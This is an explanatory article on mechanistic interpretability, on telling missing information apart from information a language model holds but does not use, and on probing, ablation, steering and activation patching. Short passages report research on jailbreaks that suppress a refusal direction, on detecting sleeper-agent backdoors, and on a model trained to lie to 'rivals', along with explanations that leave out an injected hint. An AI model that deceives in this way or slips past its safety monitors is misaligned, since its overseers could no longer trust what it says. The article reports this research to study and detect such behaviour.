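# When neural networks hold information but do not act on it

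## What it means to hold information without using it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often billions of them, that training adjusts gradually. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn in this way to continue text. When a language model gives a wrong or harmful answer, training may never have supplied a fact the answer needed, or the fact may be present inside the network but have no effect on the output. Distinguishing these explanations is a task for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour.

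Suppose someone asks two chatbots for a bathroom-cleaning routine that combines bleach and ammonia, which produce toxic chloramine gas when mixed. The first chatbot's weights don't contain this fact, and it writes the routine. The second chatbot's weights do contain it, and while it processes the request, it shows a pattern of internal activity that also appears when people ask about poison gas. It still writes the routine, so the user gets the same bad advice from both chatbots.

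The ignorant chatbot is a case of missing information. Either the weights do not store a needed piece, or the network does not represent it in any hidden state that the later computation could read. The other chatbot shows an integration failure. The network represents the needed pieces but does not combine them, or they do not reach the decision.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. This vector is called the hidden state or activation. Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and uses vectors of 3,584 numbers.

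Each layer adds to the vector and leaves the earlier contents in place. The running sum is the residual stream. In slightly simplified notation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is what the attention heads in layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ is what the feedforward layer adds. A contribution stays in the sum until some later layer cancels it. Information can therefore sit in the stream for many layers while nothing downstream responds to it.

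Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. Each head computes a query vector $q$ at the current position $t$ and a key vector $k$ at every position $t'$ up to that point. The weight it gives to position $t'$ is

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of those vectors and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then copies over a mixture of content from those positions in proportion to the weights. If a key matches the query poorly, almost nothing from that position gets across, however relevant it may be.

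Feedforward layers transform the information at each position separately. They compare the hidden state with many learned patterns and add a vector to it for each pattern that matches. This makes them work a little like a lookup table, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in them.

After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token. The whole pass then repeats with that token appended. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 10 cannot use a result that first appears in layer 20. That result can reach layer 10 only through the text, because each new token enters at the first layer on the next pass. This is part of why a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, can fix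 some of the failures described here.

A feature is a pattern in the hidden state that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "toxic gas". Single numbers in the hidden state rarely correspond to single concepts. Researchers more often find a direction, which is a line in the space of hidden states along which one property varies. They measure the property by how far the hidden state extends along that line. Barez and colleagues treat this description of features as an approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others.

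In the bleach example, if the directions for harmfulness and refusal are at right angles, the hidden state can move a long way along one without moving along the other. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, these two directions diverge most in the late layers. The paper suggests that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, work by suppressing the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present.

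### Four claims about what a model holds

People who say that a model "has" a piece of information may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it asserts about bleach and ammonia |
|---|---|
| Stored | The weights contain the fact, whether or not anyone asks about it |
| Represented | On this request, some hidden state carries the danger |
| Decodable | A probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states, can recover the danger from them |
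| Causally used | Changing the representation changes the reply in the way its content predicts |

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to a name and checked whether it could supply the name. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions. For instance, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out reasoning first.

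Part of that gap comes from how storage and recall are measured. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once in a helpful context, but it counts as recalled only if the model succeeds on all four questions. The test also measures only behaviour, so it cannot show what happened inside the model on the questions it failed. If no layer retrieved the fact, the information was missing from the model's computation on that question, even though the weights stored it.

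Decoding a property from a network's hidden states does not prove that the network represents it, because the probe may compute the property itself. For example, if the hidden states carry only the words "bleach" and "ammonia", a probe trained on labelled examples could learn that this pair means danger and report it correctly, even though the network never put the two together. A strong enough decoder could do the same from the prompt alone, which already contains all the necessary information. *Before the Choice* (2026), which deals with signals about options a model has not taken, distinguishes three possible explanations for a successful readout, all of which can be true together: the hidden state may encode relations in the environment, the network may have worked out the consequences, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the property.

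Probes can also fail to find information that is present. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose output contains enough information to identify an object. The brain has to process that output further before a simple readout could extract the object's identity.

Even a well-founded readout does not show that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step accesses. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes on Llama 3.1 8B with the model's own stated answers on a task that involves classifying queries, on three scales, by the capabilities they require. In 29.6% of queries, the probes got all three labels right and the model did not. The reverse happened in 3.6%. However, the probes had the advantage of a training set, while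 the model had only four worked examples in its prompt.

Philosophers disagree about whether an unused signal counts as a representation. Harding's 2023 account, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, requires both that the activations bear information about a property and that the system use that information to perform its task. On that account, a danger signal that affects nothing is not a representation. Baker and colleagues let the definition depend on the purpose of the research, and they accept that a state can hold relevant, easily decoded information that goes unused. We can say that a model represents a danger and ignores it only if we use a weaker sense of "represents", in which carrying the information is enough.

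### Where use breaks down

A network can fail to use a fact it holds because it retrieves an earlier fact too late. To answer where the author of a certain novel was born, for example, it has to retrieve the author before it can look up the birthplace. Suppose the author's name emerges only in layer 20, but the feedforward layers that store birthplaces are around layer 15. Both facts are in the weights, and the name appears in the hidden state, but the network can no longer look up the birthplace in that pass.

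Information can also sit in a layer or position that later steps do not read. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained models on new biomedical facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. Qwen 2.5 7B could recite nearly all the facts individually but answered only 12.4% of the combined questions correctly. When the researchers copied the hidden state for the entity named in the question from one layer to another within the same model, accuracy rose to 50.4%. The copy added no new facts, so the model must have already held useful information in a layer where later steps did not use it. The 50.4% is an upper bound because the researchers used whichever layers worked best.

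A model can also hold two pieces of information without combining them. In the cleaning request, "bleach" and "ammonia" occupy different positions, and an attention head has to carry information from one to the other before any feedforward layer can respond to the pair. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, looked for failures of this general kind in models that take images as well as text. They showed the models cards with prices, weights, colours and compatibility rules, and asked for a selection that satisfied every constraint. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but when shown eight cards together, it chose a valid combination in 19.75% of cases.

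The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked out cards from a description 97.5% of the time but chose a valid combination only 12.25% of the time, so trouble finding the right cards explains little of this failure. But reading a card and choosing a combination were tested in separate runs, so a correct reading in one does not prove that the fact was present in the other. Choosing three cards out of eight also requires searching 56 possible combinations, and a model can fail at that search even when it has all the facts.

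Finally, a signal can reach the output but be outweighed by others. Every component adds to the same sum, and the next token depends on the total. A push towards refusing the bleach request may be present but weaker than the push towards a helpful list of steps.

Evidence for this last kind of failure is hard to interpret. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was more accurate than the model. In the later layers, the two probes' sets of directions were nearly 90 degrees apart. Random sets would be about 88.7 degrees apart, so the angle indicates that the signals are unrelated, not that a special arrangement separates them. This looks more like a case where the correct answer doesn't influence the model's choice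 than one where other signals outweigh it.

A model may also be disposed not to use what it holds. A chatbot that plays a four-year-old in a story will reply "I don't know" to a question about income tax that it would otherwise answer. It does so because the reply fits the part, not because the information arrived late or went unread. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow for such cases in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, which distinguishes three sources of a bad action. The model may misjudge its situation, it may judge correctly but favour a bad outcome, or its estimate and preferences may both be sound but fail to determine what it does. A chatbot whose training rewarded compliance above everything else could represent the chloramine, connect it to the request, and still write the cleaning routine because it favours complying. On a probe's readout, this failure of preference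 can look exactly like an integration failure, with a clear danger signal followed by a helpful reply.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Supplying a fact that the weights lack requires more training data, a larger model or a document in the prompt. But more of the same data may do little when the weights store a fact and the model fails to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they stored but could not recall directly.

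Training on new data can also create another integration problem. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces one such failure to the form in which further training stores a fact. Training stores the fact as an answer to output, but the model needs to read it as an entity in the next step of a two-step question. Adding more examples in the same form does not fix this mismatch.

When a model holds information but doesn't use it, researchers hope to redirect that information so that it affects the output. Park and colleagues adjusted the model's hidden state to align its choice with the option their knowledge probe ranked highest, and accuracy rose without retraining.

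The same approach did much worse in medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of these hazards (45%). A probe on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning it ranked a random hazard above a random harmless case 98.2% of the time. The team then tried four ways to make the models' answers reflect what they held internally. The most successful corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of 65 correct detections. Another, tested on a different model, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than random interference.

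Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour, but they calculate it by subtracting a detection rate from a ranking score, which are different measures. The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished physician-written cases from real patient messages would reach an AUROC of about 83%. So the repairs may have failed partly because the model held less information about the hazards than the probe's score suggests.

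An outside monitor can read the hidden states and raise an alarm or block the reply, whether or not the model itself ever uses the signal. It also matters little if the probe supplies part of the inference, as long as it is right on new cases. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. The detector was a single direction, which could come from contrasts as simple as answering yes or no to a question about doing something dangerous. It picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. The trigger changed the hidden states so strongly that many directions would have separated triggered from untriggered cases, but a failure that nobody trained in on purpose may change them much less.

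## Testing whether information is missing or unused

Researchers can test whether a model holds a piece of information, and whether its output depends on that information, by asking the model about it, training a probe to read it, removing it from the hidden states, adding more of it, or copying it from one place to another. Asking and probing do not change the network's computation. With the other methods, researchers change a hidden state and observe the effect on the output. These methods can support stronger conclusions, although each can mislead in its own way.

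A tiny network makes the differences easy to check. A staircase light has one switch at the top and one at the bottom, and the network receives their positions as two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The hidden state simply holds both, $h = (x_1, x_2)$, and the output is a weighted sum:

$$y = u_1 x_1 + u_2 x_2$$

If $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0$, the output equals the position of the top switch. The hidden state also holds the position of the bottom switch, but this doesn't affect the output because its weight is zero.

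### Asking about each piece

The simplest test is to ask the model for each needed fact separately, then compare those answers with its answer to the question that needs them all. If it answers only the combined question incorrectly, its weights probably store the facts. But, as in the card experiment, the model may not have retrieved them while it worked on the combined question. A wrong answer to a separate question may also mean only that the model failed to recall a fact it stores.

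In the staircase network, moving the bottom switch never changes the output. A network that discarded $x_2$ at the input would behave identically, so no behavioural test could distinguish the two.

The same ambiguity arises in real models. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. The sentence raised the rate at which three small open models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, the models mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations. The explanations alone don't show whether the computation that writes them fails to use the expert's opinion or uses it without mentioning it.

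### Training a probe

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe takes the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and position and computes

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of "yes", $w$ is the direction that the probe reads and $b$ sets the threshold. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit labelled examples and leaves the network untouched.

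On the staircase network, a probe with $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = -\tfrac{1}{2}$ correctly identifies the position of the bottom switch in all four cases, even though this information has no influence on the output.

Now consider the light itself, which is on when the switches are in different positions. Logicians call this combination the exclusive-or. A linear probe can read each switch from the hidden state, but it cannot read the light. If $s(x_1, x_2)$ is the probe's score before it applies $\sigma$, then

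$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0) = w_1 + w_2 + 2b$$

A correct probe would need both scores on the right to be positive and both on the left to be negative, which is impossible when the sums are equal. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right. So the network represents both pieces of information but has not combined them.

A more powerful probe would hide the fact that the network has not combined $x_1$ and $x_2$. A probe with a small hidden layer can learn the expression $x_1 + x_2 - 2\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which gives the right answer in all four cases, but the probe would then be doing the combining itself. If the network computed the $\max$ term and stored it as a third number in its hidden state, even a linear probe could read whether the light is on.

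Linear probes are therefore the safer choice, but they can still combine some information themselves. For example, a linear probe can add separate signals for "bleach" and "ammonia" and report danger only when the sum passes a threshold high enough to require both.

#### When a probe learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and trained the same kind of probe to predict these random labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising which word has which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech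 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the second probe learned random labels almost as well as grammatical ones, its score on the real labels is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its accuracy on the random labels to 80.6% but barely changed its accuracy on the real ones, which was 97.2%.

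*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to this control, because giving each word a fixed random label can produce a fairly trivial task that looks nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially when the hidden states come from a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so it measures the probe's own contribution imperfectly. The control also detects only memorisation of single words, so it would not catch a probe that combined "bleach" with "ammonia".

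#### When a probe misses what is there

A probe can also fail on information that the hidden state holds. If a researcher trains the staircase probe only on cases where both switches are in the same position, the two switches have identical labels, and nothing in the training data determines which one the probe will read. A probe that reads the top switch will be wrong about the bottom one whenever they differ.

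Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied Google's Gemma-2-9B in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Training rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it lied to rivals on every test trial. A probe trained to read the true bit on ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Chance is 0.5, so the probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards. This score does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

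Yet a probe that trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit from the same hidden states with an AUROC of 1.000. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give are the same, so a probe that trains on them could be reading either. On rival trials they are opposites, and the probe's scores against the two labels must satisfy

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

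So a score of 0.006 for the truth is a score of 0.994 for the required answer. Checking the probe on new ally trials does not reveal the problem. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes each scored 100% on ally trials, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

The successful probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials that someone monitoring a real model might not have. It may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu tested this by replacing the stated bit with a comparison of two quantities that the model had to compute. When Gemma-2-9B was prompted to lie, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which counts against simple copying. However, no model lied reliably in this harder version of the game. The experiments show that a truth probe scoring below chance does not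 prove that the model has lost the truth, but they do not show whether the model uses it.

### Removing the information

To test whether the output depends on a property, a researcher can remove the property's direction from the hidden state and let the rest of the network run. For a direction $w$, the edited state is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The fraction measures how far the state extends along $w$, and the subtraction removes exactly that part. The test result is the change in the output.

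Removing $(0, 1)$ from the staircase network erases the bottom switch, and the output stays the same because the network doesn't use that switch. But a probe trained only on examples where the two switches match may read the direction $(1, 1)$, because both switches predict its labels equally well. Removing that direction turns the state $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 0)$, and the output falls from 1 to 0. A researcher who believed the probe was reading the bottom switch would wrongly conclude that the network uses that switch.

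In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the direction that probe used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of random directions.

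| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested in BERT, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the property mattered to the model's word predictions. A probe could identify where phrases start far more often than the 59% expected from guessing, yet erasing that information did not hurt the predictions. Erasing part of speech clearly did. Erasing grammatical relations also caused a large drop, but it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden state, and removing that many at random does nearly as much damage.

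Even the result for phrases depends on the task. In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mostly had to copy that word. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase-end information lowered it to 56.2%. The matching random removals left it at 57.5% and 57.3%. Phrase boundaries seem to help a little when the model has to work out the hidden word.

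Removing a property can also do unintended damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that the repeated-probe procedure also randomly changes the hidden states. Mean projection and LEACE remove the target property more precisely.

If removal has no effect, the network may still use the information through another route. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe "backup heads", attention heads that take over a task when a researcher disables the heads that normally do it. In one experiment they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The original head's contribution usually remains visible but looks smaller than it was.

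#### Parts of a probe that matter to the model

A direction can affect the output even when most of what the probe reads along it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for the truth of factual statements in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively and took hidden states from layer 20, where the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384.

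They ranked these features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how much a small change in it affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. The model still gave a valid answer every time, so the edits had not simply broken it.

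The contrast shrank when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and probe-only features changed 8.5%. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1%, so that direction did carry information the model uses, but the probe's geometry alone didn't identify which parts mattered. These results come from one model, one layer and one task, and nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", which made the model's answers slightly less accurate.

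#### A control with scrambled labels

Removing a random direction is a standard comparison for removing a chosen one, but it can be too lenient. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that identified which option the supposed expert had named. In Llama 3.2 3B, these recovered the differences between hidden states for different options with an $R^2$ of about 0.95 on new questions, where 1 would be perfect. Eftekharizadeh then removed the relevant direction at the point where the model gives its answer, and measured whether the beginning of its explanation shifted towards what it would have been if the expert had named another option.

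It shifted by 0.28% of the amount it would have if the expert's choice had really changed. This shift was tiny, but reliably larger than those produced by random directions with similar statistical properties. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting procedure with scrambled labels, so that the resulting directions could carry no information about which option the expert had named. These directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the apparent evidence thus came from how the procedure constructs directions, and a random-direction control would not have revealed this.

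The size of the edit also needs checking. Removing two directions of equal length can change a hidden state by very different amounts, because each removal subtracts the state's component along that direction. In the Llama comparison, the edits were similar in size, so edit size does not explain the scrambled labels' success.

### Adding more of it

Steering pushes the hidden state along a direction instead of flattening it:

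$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. Researchers often obtain $v$ by averaging the hidden states from prompts that have a property and subtracting the average from prompts that lack it. If the direction carries something the model uses, a positive $\alpha$ should move the behaviour one way and a negative $\alpha$ the other.

Pushing along $(0, 1)$ does not change the staircase network's output, however strong the push. For the light, the averaging method gives no direction to push along, because the average state is $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ whether the light is on or off, so the difference is zero.

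Successful steering shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but not that the model relied on that direction before the intervention. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may affect several features at once or work through pathways the model does not normally use. Failed steering is also ambiguous, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength.

#### Detecting a problem without controlling it

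*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared directions that detect a behaviour with directions that control it, mainly in the small model Gemma 2 2B. One behaviour was wrapping JSON data in code-block markers, which the model always did when asked for JSON. A single direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and pushing along it removed the markers on every query. None of 100 random directions did so.

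The other behaviour was inventing answers about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about fake ones, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the latter. Shifting the hidden states along the difference between the two groups' averages made the model invent answers more often. Amplifying a feature that responded to unfamiliar names did not increase refusals.

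Galeone and colleagues summarise this gap with the angle between a detecting direction $d$ and a refusing direction $r$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{d \cdot r}{\lVert d \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert}$$

The researchers found a cosine of 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees), and values between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. Unrelated directions in this space would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of around 0.02, so the researchers interpret 0.12 as a weak but real link.

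The consistency across models may reflect the word lists used to build the detecting and refusing directions more than anything the models have in common. Both directions were built from the vectors that the model's output layer assigns to typical opening words, and the lists overlap. Both directions favour "I" and disfavour "The", though they differ on "It". If all the word vectors were equally long and at right angles to one another, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11 between the two directions. A detecting direction built from hidden states, with no word list, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusing direction.

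Galeone and colleagues themselves found that the angle also fails to predict which behaviours a researcher can steer. When they separately used hidden states to build a formatting detector, it was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that controls formatting, yet formatting was easy to steer. Llama 3.2 1B refused every fake question despite a cosine of 0.20.

They had some success steering with a direction rotated 15 degrees from the detecting direction towards the refusing one. On new questions about obviously fake things, refusals rose from 40% to 73%, and on subtler fakes from 13% to 60%, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. But they did not test the unrotated direction on these questions. In an earlier trial with 20 fake questions, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question. The experiment shows that steering can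 increase refusals, but it provides little evidence that the rotation helps.

Jayabahu found a similar mismatch in the ally-and-rival game, using Gemma-2-9B prompted to lie. On trials where the bit was 1, steering along the direction from the more accurate truth probe could move the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%. Steering along the direction from the probe that scored below chance moved it between 16% and 93%. However, the steering was the same on every trial, so it may have favoured the answer "1" rather than the truth.

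#### A readable concept that did not affect choices

In *Representation Without Control* (2026), Walsh and Barkett studied the realisation effect, a finding from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after one they have settled by selling. Walsh and Barkett wanted to know whether a language model represents this difference and whether it affects the model's own bets.

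Researchers used 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled to compute a direction from the activations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. On average, the direction separated settled from unsettled outcomes in new prompts, including a set written by another model. They then steered the model both ways along this direction on 648 prompts that asked it to choose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled", but it also rose by 12 francs when they steered the other way, so the direction did not control the choice.

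Format errors left only about 480 of the 648 prompts with usable pairs of answers at each strength, which complicates the result. It is also somewhat unclear what the direction represents. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled, it was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A flaw in the prompts duplicated some of the instructions in that test, but the direction may still partly track the wording of the prompts, in which case the model could lack a usable concept of settlement rather than have one and not use it.

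### Copying a state from one run to another

Activation patching replaces part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved value. If the model's preference shifts from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The patch does not test for information the prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location.

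Researchers can patch in two directions. Copying a state from a run that works into one that fails tests whether that state is enough to restore the right answer. Copying from the failing run into the working one tests whether the right answer depends on the state being replaced. The two tests can give different results. If an output requires both components A and B, restoring A alone does not fix the output because B is still wrong, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring one fixes the output and corrupting one leaves it correct.

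When a question needs two facts, a network's answer often improves only if both are restored. A researcher who restores only one may see no improvement and wrongly decide that fact was irrelevant.

In the staircase network, copying the whole state from $(1, 1)$ into a run with $(0, 0)$ changes the output from 0 to 1. The copy changes both switches, so this result does not show whether the bottom one matters. Copying only the second number leaves the output at 0. Barez and colleagues describe an equivalent test for language models, in which the researcher swaps only the part of the hidden state that a probe reads.

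A patch can also supply a correct answer that the network did not compute for that input. Suppose the staircase network now has to report whether the light is on, and it outputs "on" whenever at least one switch is in position 1. It is right in three cases and wrong for $(1, 1)$. Copying the state from $(0, 0)$ into the run on $(1, 1)$ produces the correct answer, "off", because the light is off in both cases, but the network still cannot compute the exclusive-or.

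Researchers need to compare a patch with patches from donors that lack the relevant content. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which studies how models pick up a rule from examples, uses a donor prompt with the same rule but different random words. Anything this donor restores cannot depend on the particular words. The paper also patches random attention heads outside the group thought to pick up the rule.

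Such controls matter much more in some experiments than in others. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), patching random activations into runs on 32 arithmetic word problems recovered essentially none of the difference between answering with and without written reasoning. Eftekharizadeh got the opposite result when copying states from the computation that chose an answer into the one that explained it. The explanation moved by 0.194 on the paper's scale when the donor state came from a run in which the expert had named the same option, and by 0.189 when the expert had named a different one, so almost the entire effect came from inserting a foreign state, regardless of its content.

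A failed patch does not prove that the information is irrelevant either. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, the copied value may not fit its new context, other parts of the network may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on a pattern spread across more of the network than the patch covers.

### Choosing the best patch after the fact

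Researchers can also copy a hidden state from one layer to another within a single prompt, as Dai, Rao and colleagues did with their biomedical questions. But this requires choosing which layer to copy from and which to copy into, and a model with 32 layers has $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ possible pairs.

If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, the chance that at least one would do so is

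$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1024} \approx 0.64$$

An experiment that counted a question as repaired whenever any pair worked would then count 64% of questions as repaired, even if the patches did nothing useful. Copying only from later layers to earlier ones would leave 496 pairs and reduce the figure to 39%. These figures would be lower if neighbouring layers' successes coincided, which they tend to do because the layers hold similar states. The figures would be higher for questions with only a few plausible answers, where accidental success is much more likely than 0.1%.

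*Hopping Too Late* (2024) takes questions that need two facts and copies the model's states from later layers back to earlier ones. It counts a question as a success if any pair of layers yields the correct answer. It presents this as a measure of potential and leaves the choice of layers to future work. This is a reasonable way to find promising layers, but it doesn't show how often copying between layers chosen in advance would work on new questions.

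The remedy is to choose the layers on one set of questions and test them on another, but doing this only partly can leave the problem in place. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two procedures. In the first, researchers use other cases to draw up a list of candidate layers but still pick the best layer and position within each case. In the second, they fix the locations before looking at the case, then compare the result with matched controls. Only the second removes the advantage gained by choosing the best location after seeing the results.

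One effect in Eftekharizadeh's results disappeared under this treatment. On the data used for design choices, removing the expert direction from Llama 3.2 1B had a small effect whose confidence interval excluded zero. On the final test data, the estimate had the opposite sign and its interval included zero.

Eftekharizadeh chose the layer in each model where a direction most easily recovered the expert's option, without considering whether the intervention worked there. This led to layer 3 in one model and layer 2 in another, both close to the prompt text that states the option. The rule prevents inflated successes, but it may explain some of the failures, because later steps may use the information at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to read. Choosing the layer by the intervention's effect on a separate set of questions would address both problems.

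### A decision procedure

*From Approximation to Emergence* argues that evidence for a mechanism is strong when patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The pattern is slightly different for an integration failure. Removing the unused information from its original location should change nothing, but copying it to where later steps can read it should repair the answer. Erasing the information from the copied state should then undo the repair.

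For a particular error, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Ask the model for each needed piece separately, in several wordings, and let it reason before answering. If it never produces a piece that the prompt doesn't supply, missing information is the likeliest explanation.
2. Train linear probes on examples in which each piece varies independently of the others, then apply them to the runs that failed. If the model can state a piece when asked but no probe finds it in those runs, it probably failed to retrieve the piece, although the probe may have missed it.
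3. Remove or swap each piece that a probe can read. Compare the effect with that of random and scrambled-label directions that change the hidden state by the same amount. If the output moves as the content predicts, the model uses that piece, and the cause may be another missing piece, a stronger competing signal or a preference for the bad answer.
4. If the output does not move, copy the piece to a layer or position chosen on other questions. Count it as an integration failure if this repairs new questions more often than donors without the piece do.
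5. If no intervention has a specific effect, leave the diagnosis open. The model may not use the piece, it may have a backup copy, or the tests may have looked in the wrong place.

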